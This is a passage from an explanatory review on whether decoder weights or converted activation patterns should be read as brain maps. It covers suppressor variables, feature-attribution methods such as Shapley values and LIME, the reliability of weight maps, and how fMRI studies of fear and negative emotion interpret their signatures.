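A pattern is also a worse decoder than the filter it came from, because it doesn't cancel the noise. For example, using the pattern (1, 0) as weights removes channel 2. Researchers who want both a prediction and a map need to keep both the filter and the pattern.

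Researchers can also convert an activation pattern a back into weights w, since w is proportional to Σₓ⁻¹a. This is useful when two datasets share the same signal but have different noise. Researchers can estimate the pattern from the first dataset and combine it with the covariance matrix of the second to get weights suited to the second dataset's noise.

### Are converted weights more repeatable?

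If a map describes something general about the brain, data from a second group of people should produce a similar map. Haufe and colleagues expected patterns to be more stable than filters, because filters depend on the noise. They reported that filters often differed considerably even between recordings of one person in a single session, while the patterns changed little.

In their study of cognition, Tian and Zalesky measured how well decoder weights agree between groups of people, before and after conversion. They repeatedly drew 400 unrelated people, divided them into two groups of 200, trained a decoder on each group and compared the two lists of weights. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical lists and about 0 for unrelated ones. For ridge decoders, agreement between the raw weights averaged 0.11 to 0.15, depending on which cognitive score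 the decoder predicted. Converting the weights into activation patterns raised the average to between 0.18 and 0.36.

The converted weights were more repeatable on average, but their repeatability varied more across the 100 pairs of groups, with a standard deviation of 0.18 to 0.25, compared with 0.04 for the raw ridge weights. In one typical pair for fluid intelligence, the converted map had positive values in the temporal cortex for the first group but mainly in the prefrontal cortex and striatum for the second, so a study with a single group of 200 people could have published either map.

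Many studies would not have detected unstable weights, because they check stability by comparing weights across cross-validation folds. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their people. Tian and Zalesky found that agreement between ridge weights was above 0.98 across folds but poor across separate groups of people.

Larger samples help a great deal. In *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023) used resting scans of 5,260 children to predict 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health. They split the children into halves of about 2,630 in 126 ways. The table shows their results for kernel ridge regression, which predicts a child's score from the scores of children with similar scans. The version they used is equivalent to a linear decoder.

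| Measures predicted | Agreement of raw weights | Agreement of separate tests | Agreement of converted weights | Correlation of predicted and actual scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Personality | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Mental health | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Converted weights from samples of 200 children agreed better with each other than raw weights from samples of 2,630 did. Chen and colleagues recommend against interpreting raw weights even in studies with thousands of participants. They also compared four prediction methods trained on the same children, and the converted weights from different methods correlated at 0.63 to 0.97.

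The two studies disagree about how repeatable the results are when each connection is tested separately. Chen and colleagues, who studied children, found these results less repeatable than converted weights at every sample size. Tian and Zalesky describe them as the most repeatable measure in their study, though still below 0.4 for cognition. Chen and colleagues' finding is surprising because a converted least-squares decoder gives mathematically the same map as analysing each channel separately. They suspect that penalties explain the difference. A penalty pulls predictions towards the average, which may make the predicted scores more repeatable than the measured ones.

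Two converted maps could also agree partly because brains have similar connections, whatever the decoder was predicting. A strong penalty smooths the pattern by the covariance of the channels, and this covariance is probably similar in any two large groups of children. The last column of the table gives some reason to suspect this. For mental health, the converted maps agreed at 0.53, although the predictions correlated with the actual scores at only 0.07. Haufe and colleagues advise against putting much trust in the map of such a weak decoder.

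Chen and colleagues prove that repeatability alone is not enough. Write f for the true map, f_S for the map estimated from a sample, and f̄ for the average of f_S over all possible samples. The expected squared error then has two parts:

E‖f − f_S‖² = ‖f − f̄‖² + E‖f_S − f̄‖²

Error has two parts, which are bias, the amount by which the method is wrong on average, and variation between samples. A more repeatable map has less variation but not necessarily less bias. For example, a penalty strong enough to set every weight to zero would give perfectly repeatable maps that were completely wrong. In Chen and colleagues' data, kernel ridge regression gave more repeatable converted maps of cognition than ordinary ridge regression (0.75 against 0.68) but less accurate predictions (0.16 against 0.25). They suggest greater bias as one explanation.

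The evidence therefore supports converting the weights, but a repeatable pattern still needs a decoder that predicts well.

### How common the conversion has become

Studies that predict behaviour or traits from brain scans now often include the conversion as a routine step, usually called the "Haufe transform". Chen, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health*, applied it to all their models of 1,858 children and called interpreting raw weights "highly misleading". They justify the conversion with a two-channel suppressor example in which the disturbance is head movement. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses almost the same example. In a study of children with dyslexia, Giubergia, Mascheretti and colleagues (2026), in *An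 Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, give a similar warning about classifier weights. *Investigating the impact of stressful life events on neuroanatomy across adolescence* justifies the conversion in only one sentence, citing interpretability and reliability.

The choice between raw and converted weights can change a study's findings even when researchers group channels into larger brain networks. In *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results*, Li, Segel and colleagues (2024) predicted the ages of 965 adults from their brain connections and looked for networks related to age. They found different networks with the raw weights than with converted weights or a separate correlation for each connection.

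However, researchers do not all compute the same quantity. The study of ethnicity and race calculates the covariance of each connection with the predictions on the training data. *Exploring the link between body physiology and cognition* calculates correlations instead, using predictions for people outside the training data. As the simulation showed, covariance and correlation can give different maps of the same signal when some channels are noisier than others.

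Many of these papers call the converted values "feature importance", which can confuse readers because a suppressor may be very important to a decoder's accuracy and still have a converted value of zero. *Translating phenotypic prediction models from big to small anatomical MRI data* is more careful. It converts a model that predicts memory and cognition scores from the brightness of each voxel in a structural scan, and explains that a positive value means a brighter voxel goes with a higher *predicted* score.

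*Multilayer meta-matching* uses converted weights as a standard for judging other maps. The paper tests whether training a model on other traits first distorts its map of a new trait. No true map was available for comparison, so the paper uses the converted weights of a kernel ridge model trained on a full dataset and calls them "pseudo ground truth". This standard is imperfect because it would include any noise left in the kernel ridge model's predictions.

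## Do other ways of scoring features avoid the problem?

A deep neural network has no single weight for each channel, so researchers use *feature attribution* methods, which score how important each channel is to the output. These methods are part of explainable AI (XAI), and people also apply them to linear decoders. Most of them still score suppressor channels as important.

### What the scores become on a linear decoder

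Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, reason that an explanation method should at least work on a linear model, since that is the simplest neural network. They tried several methods on the two-channel example with weights of 1 and −1.

The simplest method uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one reading rises and the others stay fixed. For ŝ = w·x, the gradient for channel j is wⱼ, so the gradient map is the weight map. DeConvNet and Guided BackProp, two methods for image networks, differ from the gradient only in how they treat a network's nonlinear units. A linear decoder has no such units, so both methods also return w.

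Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output and divides it among the channels. Under its basic rule, each channel's share in a linear decoder is its weight times its reading, wⱼxⱼ. On the earlier trial with a gun and a drift of −2, the readings were −1.5 and −2, so the shares are −1.5 and +2. They add up to the correct estimate of +0.5 because the drift cancels in the sum. But each share still includes the drift, so the channel without any signal has the larger share, and the channel with the signal seems to count against a gun.

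Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for many other methods, including LIME, on the two-channel problem. LIME fits a linear model to the decoder's outputs for inputs close to a chosen one. If the decoder is linear, LIME approximately recovers its weights, up to a scaling factor.

Permutation importance measures how much worse a decoder performs after a researcher shuffles one channel's readings across trials. In the example with weights of 1 and 2, shuffling the suppressor, channel 2, lowers accuracy from 99% to about 88%. This is below the 93% that a decoder without channel 2 achieves, because the original decoder still adds twice channel 2, which now brings in unrelated noise.

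Shapley values come from game theory. They average how much the output changes when a channel's reading becomes known, over every order in which the channels could become known. Something has to stand in for the readings that are still unknown, and there are two common choices:

- *Interventional* Shapley values fill them in from the data without regard to the known readings. On a linear decoder, channel j then gets wⱼ times the difference between its reading and its average, so the suppressor gets credit whenever its reading is not average.
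- *Conditional* Shapley values fill them in with what usually accompanies the known readings. The suppressor gets nothing when it comes first, but when it comes after channel 1 it corrects the estimate, and it keeps half of that correction. On the trial with the gun, each channel gets roughly half of the final +½.

A few methods, including the activation pattern and the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM), give the suppressor a score of zero. FIRM takes the decoder's average output at each value of a channel and measures how much this average varies. Both methods depend on how the output varies with a channel in real data, and a good decoder's output does not vary with a suppressor.

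### A test with a known answer

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* compared these methods on artificial 8 × 8 pixel images. The images had the same layout as in Haufe and colleagues' simulation, so the pixels in the upper right corner were suppressors because they contained the distractor but no signal. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. The classifiers were almost perfectly accurate at the highest strength.

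Each map's score was the chance that a random pixel with signal ranked above a random pixel without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the highest strength, the activation pattern and FIRM scored close to 1, as did two methods by Kindermans and colleagues that extend patterns to neural networks. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6. Shapley values and relevance propagation fell in between, even though the Shapley method accounted for correlations between pixels.

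The raw weights, gradients, LIME, permutation importance, Shapley values and relevance propagation all assigned importance to the upper right corner. Permutation importance and relevance propagation scored it much higher than the lower left corner, where the signal appeared without the distractor.

The test defines the right answer as the pixels associated with the label, and an activation pattern estimates that association, so it is not surprising that activation patterns scored best. The result is more informative about the other methods, whose users often assume that a highlighted feature is related to the label. *Scrutinizing XAI* does not claim that its figures apply to other kinds of data, because its images were designed to contain suppressors.

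### Nonlinear decoders

Nonlinear decoders also need to cancel noise. Kindermans and colleagues studied VGG-16, a deep network that classifies photographs, and estimated the signal that each neuron detects in its input. In the higher layers, a neuron's weights captured little more of this signal than random directions did.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with three channels:

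x₁ = s₁ + d

x₂ = s₂ − d

x₃ = d

The label depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best decoder computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. Its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂), so channel 3 usually gets a nonzero score even though it records only the disturbance.

Their method, PatternLocal, first uses LIME or a similar method to find a list of weights w that approximates the decoder near one input. It then converts w into a pattern, as in the linear case, but gives more influence to data near that input. In the example, the covariance of channel 3 with the local score is

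Var(d) × (w₁ − w₂ + w₃) = Var(d) × (s₂ − s₁ + s₁ − s₂) = 0

so the suppressor gets no credit. This calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the channels would vary almost independently, and the conversion would give back nearly the original weights.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images of shapes hidden in noise. It clearly beat the other attribution methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, or when the shapes moved and rotated. But when the shapes moved and the noise was correlated, simple edge-detection filters, which ignore the decoder, did as well or better.

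They also had a network classify artificial lesions in brain scans as compact or irregular. The table shows how far the importance would have to move to match the true lesions (0 is perfect) and how much of it lay outside them. The last two columns count only regions with a score above 0.9 (the maximum is 1).

| Method | Distance, all regions | Outside lesions, all regions | Distance, top regions | Outside lesions, top regions |
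|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |

Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the real one, did better than PatternLocal across all regions. For the top regions, PatternLocal had the smallest distance of all nine methods, but 83% of its importance there lay outside the lesions. For integrated gradients, that share was 54%, though it varied greatly between images.

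PatternLocal is a promising correction for LIME, but these results do not show that it finds a signal reliably. Gjølbye and colleagues also chose its settings by comparing maps with the true answer on a separate set of images, which researchers who study emotion in real brains can't do because they have no true answer.

### Explaining the decoder or explaining the data

All these tests rely on the assumption that suppressors should score zero, and there is a strong case against it. The decoder multiplies channel 2 by a nonzero weight, so removing the channel lowers accuracy, and a fault in its sensor would spoil the predictions. An engineer who maintains a brain-computer interface needs to know this, but the activation pattern would give the channel a score of zero. The pattern would also highlight the noisy copy from the earlier example, even though changing that channel's readings would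 not affect the output. The weights, not the pattern, therefore describe the decoder correctly. *Scrutinizing XAI* itself accepts that scores measuring a feature's influence on the output may be useful for debugging.

This defence works only for methods that describe the decoder, and some popular ones may not do so reliably in deep networks. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one version of the training data, a watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another it appeared on half of each, and in a third it never appeared. The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. They ranked a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time when the test images had the same imbalance, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

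Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups, including the networks trained on images without it. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in the importance of that area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect conspicuous edges in the image, so a highlighted watermark is poor evidence that a network learned to rely on it.

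Researchers who use Shapley values have a similar dispute about what to explain. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the answer depends on the application. They trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, then changed each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average, one by one. The predicted risk fell much more when they ranked features by interventional Shapley values than by conditional ones, which give some credit to features the model does not use. Interventional values are therefore the better guide for someone who wants to change the model's decision.

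Their other test used gene activity from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. With a lasso model, conditional Shapley values identified more of the 40 than interventional values did, because a lasso often keeps one gene from a correlated group and drops the rest. But interventional values worked about as well when the team replaced the lasso with a penalty that spreads weight across correlated genes.

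Researchers still disagree about whether to use interventional or conditional values. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost all purposes, because conditional ones do not distinguish association from causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management, because interventional ones test the model on combinations of readings that never occur. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious difficulties with both. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits the value so that researchers can report the two kinds of information separately.

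Neither choice solves the suppressor problem, because both give credit to a suppressor. Conditional values correct a different error by giving credit to a noisy copy whose weight is zero.

### Stating what a score should detect

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues trace the confusion to the way researchers develop these methods. Researchers usually design an algorithm first and then call whatever it highlights "important", which leaves no independent standard for judging whether the result is wrong. A common check is to remove the highlighted features and see whether accuracy falls, but removing a suppressor also lowers accuracy. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start with what a user needs to know, state it as a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it on data with known answers.

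They propose one such requirement, the *statistical association property*, under which a method may give a feature a non-zero score only if that feature is statistically associated with the label. This prevents suppressors from getting credit, but it can also exclude features that matter. Suppose two channels are each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is their product. Neither channel alone is associated with the label, so an activation pattern would give both a score of zero, even though together they determine the label exactly.

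Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, acknowledge that scoring one feature at a time misses such combinations. They argue that telling them apart from suppressors requires knowledge of causes, and illustrate this with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In their simplified formula, blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. The formula predicts a reading of 125 both for a healthy person who ate 100 grams and for a person with diabetes who ate nothing. Once the glucose reading is known, a big breakfast is evidence against diabetes, so ordinary Shapley values give carbohydrates a negative score, even though one big breakfast does not protect anyone from diabetes.

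Martin and Haufe's version calculates what would happen if someone *set* the glucose level instead of measuring it. We then couldn't use the level to predict diabetes, whether or not we knew what the person ate for breakfast, so carbohydrates get a score of zero. The calculation requires a diagram of what causes what, and it assumes that no hidden variable influences several of the measured ones. Researchers who decode emotions from thousands of voxels rarely have such a diagram.

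Some of the disagreement disappears once the claims are precise. A weight describes how a channel, even a suppressor, affects the decoder's output, but it doesn't describe the emotion. It also doesn't describe what happens when the source of the noise changes. In the first example, if the scanner drift rises by one, both channels rise by one and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues use a similar case to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In their case, a hiring model's weight on an applicant's sex might remove the influence of sex from the other inputs.

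The remaining disagreement is about whether an explanation should describe the decoder or the brain, and the answer depends on who needs the explanation. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know which inputs the decoder uses. A neuroscientist who publishes a map of fear is making a claim about the brain, and so needs evidence that the highlighted regions are related to fear.

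## How have brain-imaging studies of emotion read their decoder maps?

Researchers who publish a brain map of an emotion usually name regions from it, and which regions they name can depend on whether they read raw weights or activation patterns. Some teams convert their weights to activation patterns first, some read the raw weights, and a few compare both with a separate test of each voxel. When all three agree, as they largely do for fear, there is good evidence that the named regions express the signal. The evidence is much weaker when a study shows only that its raw weights are reliable, because a suppressor's weight can be reliable too.

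### The signature of subjective fear

Zhou and colleagues checked their fear decoder more thoroughly than most. They had 67 participants imagine being in the situation shown in each of 80 photographs, and averaged each person's brain images for each fear rating from 1 to 5. They trained the decoder on the resulting 333 images using support vector regression, a linear method that ignores small errors and penalises large weights.

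The within-person correlation of 0.89 between predicted and actual ratings was calculated from only four or five averaged images per person. The correlation was 0.57 across all 333 images, and the average within-person correlation for single pictures was 0.38. The decoder clearly tracks fear, but much of its output reflects something else, which an activation pattern would also include.

Zhou and colleagues made three kinds of map. One showed whether each voxel's activity, tested separately, rose or fell with the fear ratings. Another showed the decoder's raw weights, and the third showed those weights converted into activation patterns. They converted the weights because voxels with large weights might only be controlling for noise.

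Virtually all regions with significant weights also had significant pattern values, and the activation patterns closely resembled the results of testing each voxel separately. Regions that appeared in both the weight and pattern maps included the amygdala, the insula, the midcingulate cortex and the periaqueductal gray, a small midbrain area involved in defensive reactions. The team concluded that fear is represented in many brain systems, not in a single "fear centre".

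The paper reports that regions with significant weights nearly always had significant pattern values, but it does not give the number of regions that had a significant pattern value without a significant weight. A region whose activity tracks fear but duplicates information from other regions would fall into this second group. The caption of the main figure appears to swap the two maps, describing the weight map's colours as "associations" and the pattern map's colours as "weights".

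Requiring a voxel to pass both tests is a sensible way to exclude suppressors, but it also excludes noisy copies. A voxel that passes both can still have a weight with the wrong sign. In the earlier example with weights of 0.6 and −0.3, channel 2 would pass both tests in a large enough sample, even though its weight is negative and its pattern value is positive. The overlap is therefore a conservative and probably incomplete list of regions that express the signal.

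The team also argues that accurate prediction requires many brain systems. A decoder restricted to the amygdala reached a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.57 for the whole brain. The amygdala result is good evidence that some voxels there carry information about fear. The whole-brain advantage is weaker evidence that other regions do too, because extra voxels can improve prediction by cancelling noise. Stronger evidence for a widespread signal is that decoders trained on small spheres of voxels predicted fear above chance in many parts of the brain.

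Some of that signal may not be specific to fear. The team asked other people to rate the same pictures for several emotions. The decoder's average response to a picture correlated at 0.77 with its fear rating, but also at 0.66 with its arousal rating and 0.64 with its disgust rating. A voxel on the map could therefore be responding to arousal or disgust.

### Studies that convert before naming regions

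Conversion matters most when a conclusion depends on whether activity goes up or down. In *Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2026) showed 59 people silent video clips, most of them unpleasant. The researchers cued participants to react naturally, to reappraise the clip (for instance, by imagining a good outcome) or to accept their feelings without trying to change them. The label was the instruction participants received, not a rating of how they felt.

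Linear classifiers distinguished acceptance from natural reactions with 78% accuracy, and reappraisal from natural reactions with 83%. In 33 other people, accuracy was 70% and 88% in a test that compared two images from the same person.

Jiang and colleagues tested the reliability of the weights by resampling their participants 10,000 times. They then converted the weights for the same reason as the fear study. In the converted maps, amygdala activity was higher during acceptance than during natural reactions, and lower during reappraisal. Raw weights could not have shown this, because their signs can be wrong. The raw and converted maps were similar in most voxels, and separate tests of each voxel supported the converted maps.

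The contrast is still hard to interpret psychologically. People felt less negative when they reappraised a clip, so the pattern for reappraisal probably reflects both the effort of reinterpreting the clip and the weaker emotion that resulted.

Raw and converted maps do not always agree. In *Neural representation of emotional valence in human amygdala and surrounding regions*, Bo, Cui and colleagues (2026) scanned 20 people while they looked at 60 pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures. The team used lasso regression on voxels in and around the amygdala to predict each picture's standard pleasantness rating, which came from other people.

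In the core of the amygdala, the predictions correlated with the ratings at only 0.16, about the same as predictions from the region's average activity. After conversion, 98.8% of the voxels there appeared to respond more to unpleasant pictures. When the team included the surrounding tissue, 18.9% of voxels appeared to respond more to pleasant ones.

Bo and colleagues then checked both maps of this larger region against the voxels' average responses. Voxels with positive raw weights, which a reader might take to prefer pleasant pictures, showed no significant preference (p = 0.26). Voxels with positive converted values did prefer pleasant pictures (p = 0.03). The raw-weight result is more informative, because some agreement between the converted values and the average responses was built in. The team made and checked the maps with the same scans, and a converted value already measures how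 a voxel's response varies with predicted pleasantness.

In the larger region, the decoder also predicted pleasantness better than average activity did. Bo and colleagues take this as evidence that the voxels there have different preferences. But the decoder could also have gained its advantage by cancelling noise, so the converted map is better evidence for this claim than the difference in accuracy.

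Converting a decoder's weights cannot correct a problem with the labels it was trained on. In *Identifying the Neural Correlates of Resting State Affect Processing Dynamics*, Fialkowski and Bush (2022) trained classifiers on people's responses to pictures, with labels for pleasantness and arousal. They used these classifiers to estimate how 94 people's emotional states changed during rest in the scanner, then trained new decoders to predict the estimated changes. After converting the new decoders' weights, they kept voxels whose average value was extreme compared with 500 maps made from shuffled labels. They found clusters in regions associated with emotional reactions and their regulation.

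The new decoders' labels came from the original classifiers' output. If scanner noise affected that output, the noise became part of the labels, and voxels containing it could appear on the final map even after a correct conversion.

### A warning without a conversion

*Emotion regulation in bipolar disorder type-I* compared 19 patients with 17 healthy people. Participants looked at unpleasant or neutral pictures and either let their emotions flow or tried to reduce them. Linear classifiers distinguished the two instructions with 63% to 75% accuracy. They distinguished patients from healthy people with about 60% accuracy when participants tried to reduce their emotions, but no better than chance when participants let them flow.

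The researchers mapped the top 5% of the weights, keeping only clusters of at least five voxels. Selecting a fixed percentage of the weights always produces a map, however weak the decoder is. The researchers also used shuffled labels to calculate a p-value for each voxel's weight.

The paper warns that a high weight does not directly mean greater activity, but its discussion still draws conclusions about brain function from the weights. It suggests that patients may compensate for interference from their emotional reactions, and cites the high negative weights of two frontal regions as a sign of this. It also takes the weights of visual regions as a hint that patients process images differently. The warning should have ruled out these conclusions too, because a region with a large weight might not differ between patients and healthy people.

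The opposite problem arises with the amygdala, which contributed little to the classifier that separated patients from healthy people. When the researchers analysed amygdala activity separately, they found that trying to reduce emotion lowered it in healthy people but not in patients. They suggest that the amygdala contributed little to the classifier because regulating emotion involves more widespread networks. Another possible explanation is that other voxels already supplied the same information. If so, the small weight is no evidence that the amygdala is unimportant.

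### Why reliable weights can still mislead

Many studies use *bootstrapping* to decide which weights to show. Researchers draw a new sample from their original participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and retrain the decoder. They repeat this thousands of times to see how much each weight varies, then keep the voxels whose weights are reliably different from zero.

Bootstrapping can show whether a weight is likely to differ from zero in another sample of similar people. But a suppressor's weight will differ from zero in any large sample, because using the suppressor improves the decoder's predictions. In the earlier example with weights of 1 and 2, channel 2 carried no signal, yet a least-squares decoder trained on 100 independent trials would give it a weight about ten standard errors from zero. With 400 trials, the weight would be about twenty standard errors from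 zero. Collecting more data therefore makes the misleading weight look more convincing. The simulation by Haufe and colleagues showed the same thing with 64 channels.

*Permutation tests* have a similar weakness. Researchers shuffle the labels, retrain the decoder many times and check whether the real weight is larger than the weights from shuffled data. Shuffling breaks the link between the label and every channel, which leaves no signal for a suppressor to clean up. The real labels preserve that link, so the suppressor's real weight differs from its shuffled weights. In the same example with 100 trials, it would be about four standard deviations from the shuffled average, which passes the p = 0.01 threshold that the bipolar study used.

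Neither test can recover a noisy copy whose best weight is zero, however large the sample.

Both methods are more useful for activation patterns, where a large sample will usually show that a suppressor's value is zero. But if the decoder's output still contains some of the shared noise, the resulting error in the pattern will also pass a bootstrap test.

### What a virtual lesion removes

Another approach is to delete part of a decoder and see how well it still predicts. Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015), in *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, called this a "virtual lesion". Their decoder predicted how negative people felt, on a scale from 1 to 5, after looking at unpleasant and neutral pictures. They trained it on 121 people and tested it on 61 others. In the test group, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings within each person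 averaged 0.92. The decoder distinguished brain images for the highest rating from those for the lowest with 93.5% accuracy.

They bootstrapped the raw weights and kept 5,303 of 328,796 voxels. They say a positive weight means that greater activity predicts more negative emotion, which is correct only if every other voxel stays the same. They then grouped the remaining voxels into nine clusters by how their contributions varied together from trial to trial, and tested each cluster alone and the decoder with each cluster removed in turn. The table gives five of the nine clusters.

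| Cluster | Accuracy, cluster alone | Accuracy, cluster removed | Correlation with ratings, cluster alone | Correlation with ratings, cluster removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual (lateral occipital) | 83.0% | 85.1% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Sensorimotor and cerebellum | 78.7% | 91.5% | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Amygdala and insula | 59.6% | 91.5% | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| Parahippocampal gyrus | 51.1% | 85.1% | −0.05 | 0.83 |
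| Precuneus and caudate | 48.9% | 89.4% | −0.15 | 0.85 |

With all nine clusters, accuracy was 91.5% and the correlation was 0.89. Removing any one cluster did not significantly reduce accuracy, and no cluster alone did as well as the full decoder. Chang and colleagues conclude that no single system was necessary or sufficient for predicting negative emotion.

That conclusion is reasonable for prediction, but it does not establish what the brain needs to produce the emotion. The participants' brains were intact during scanning, so if the amygdala influences activity in other regions, the voxels left after the deletion still reflect that influence.

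In the earlier example of the noisy copy, suppose that region 2 gets its signal only from region 1. Deleting region 1 from the data and retraining the decoder on region 2 lowers accuracy only from about 93% to 86%, so region 1 seems dispensable. But damage to region 1 in a real brain would remove the signal from both regions.

A deletion can also lower accuracy by removing suppressors, and the parahippocampal cluster may be an example. Its score alone was unrelated to the ratings, but the decoder did slightly worse without it. The evidence is weak because the drop was not statistically significant, and individual voxels in the cluster could still carry signal even if their weighted sum does not. Converting the weights would test this more directly.

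Removing voxels can improve a decoder when researchers apply it to a new task. Jiang and colleagues tested their reappraisal decoder on 33 people who had used a similar strategy to reduce pain from heat. It performed poorly until they excluded the visual network, which raised its accuracy to 76%. Visual voxels that helped the decoder with video clips probably hindered it when the stimulus was heat.

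A virtual lesion tests how much a decoder depends on a group of voxels in a particular dataset, which is useful when designing a smaller decoder. To find out what happens when a brain region stops working, researchers need evidence from real lesions or stimulation.

### A fingerprint or a statistical summary?

Even a correctly converted map may not resemble the brain activity during any single experience of an emotion. Clark-Polner, Johnson and Barrett made this objection in *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis Does Not Provide Evidence to Support the Existence of Basic Emotions* (2017). The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the brain constructs emotions from more general processes, so one instance of fear may differ greatly from another. According to the rival theory of basic emotions, fear, anger and a few other emotions each have their own characteristic brain activity.

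Studies of single regions had not found such fingerprints. *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* describes a meta-analysis in which every area that responded to one basic emotion also responded to at least one other. Decoders seemed to avoid this problem. *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation* (2013) suggested that a pattern spread across the brain might be a neural signature of anger, even if no single region was specific to it.

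Clark-Polner and colleagues reply that the pattern a classifier learns is a statistical summary of many varied instances and need not be present in any of them. Suppose, for example, that each instance of fear raises activity by 3 units in just one of three voxels, chosen at random, and that each voxel also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best linear decoder adds up the activity of the three voxels and is right about 96% of the time. Its activation pattern has the same positive value in all three voxels, even though each instance of fear activates only one.

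Converting decoder weights into an activation pattern cannot show how much instances of an emotion vary. The pattern is correct as an average, but individual instances may not resemble it. Zhou and colleagues accept this point and describe their fear signature as a statistical summary of a highly variable set of instances.

It is harder to establish how much the brain activity behind an emotion varies between people. Chang and colleagues also trained a separate decoder for each person, and the weights correlated with those of the shared decoder at only 0.11 on average. The team attributes the low similarity to noise in the individual maps, though it could also mean that people differ greatly. The shared decoder predicted people's ratings of individual pictures better than their own decoders did (0.66 against 0.54), which fits the noise explanation. Raw weights are too unstable to settle the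 question, and comparing activation patterns would be a fairer test.

The evidence against a fingerprint is more direct for *perceived* emotions. *Modality-specific brain representations during automatic processing of face, voice and body expressions* looked for brain areas that represent an emotion the same way whether a face, voice or body expresses it. It found none and rejected the idea of shared representations. But recognising fear in someone's face is different from being afraid, so this result does not rule out a common pattern for felt fear.

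In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue against the "decoder's dictum", the assumption that if researchers can decode information from brain activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents that information. If they are right, a decoder might predict fear from differences in activity that the brain does not use.

### Signatures as measures

Researchers who build signatures can accept these objections and still defend signatures as measuring instruments. In *Representation, Pattern Information, and Brain Signatures*, Kragel, Koban and colleagues (2018) argue that predictive models make precise, falsifiable predictions and relate brain activity to mental states more strongly than traditional methods do. They also acknowledge that these models are only beginning to explain how the brain represents mental states. Barrett and Tor Wager, who worked on the fear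 and negative-emotion signatures, are both co-authors, so the two camps are closer than the dispute suggests.

Using a signature is simple, and the two uses below don't require anyone to interpret a map. *Temporal Interactions between Neural Proxies for Memory Recall, Negative Affect, and Emotion* multiplies each brain image by the weights of the negative-emotion signature to get a single score for each moment of a scan. In *A test of affect processing bias in response to affect regulation*, Bush and Kilts (2022) used a decoder of pleasantness to give 40 adults feedback while they were in the scanner. The word "FEEL" became brighter on the screen as their decoded brain state became more positive, and they used this feedback to put themselves in a positive state. Their decoded brain responses to the next picture were then more positive too.

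The negative-emotion signature has performed well in new data. *Affective neural signatures do not distinguish women with emotion dysregulation*, an analysis of three studies, found that its score was about two standard deviations higher for negative than for neutral pictures (d = 2.07). *Brain mediators of negative affect-induced physical symptom reporting* found a difference of about one standard deviation, both in patients with unexplained physical symptoms and in healthy people. The signature is also fairly specific to negative emotion. Chang and colleagues used it to distinguish negative emotion from physical pain with 93% accuracy, and it did not reliably distinguish strong from mild pain.

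Raw weights are the right ones for measurement because they cancel noise, but a suppressor can make measurement worse if the noise changes. In the example with weights of 1 and 2, the noise in the two channels was negatively correlated. If the correlation were equally strong but positive in another scanner or task, the same weights would add noise instead of cancelling it. Accuracy would fall from 99% to about 81%, below the 93% that channel 1 achieves alone. Researchers therefore need to test a signature in each new setting, and some signatures fail. In the analysis of three studies, a signature for sadness gave slightly higher scores for neutral pictures than for negative ones (d = −0.23).

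Testing a signature on new data checks its total score, not its individual weights. Zhou and colleagues found that about 10,000 voxels, drawn at random from across the brain, were enough for their method to reach its best predictions of fear. Many different sets of voxels can therefore predict fear about equally well, so a signature's success in new data is not evidence for any particular region on its map.

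## Does an activation pattern show which brain regions cause an emotion?

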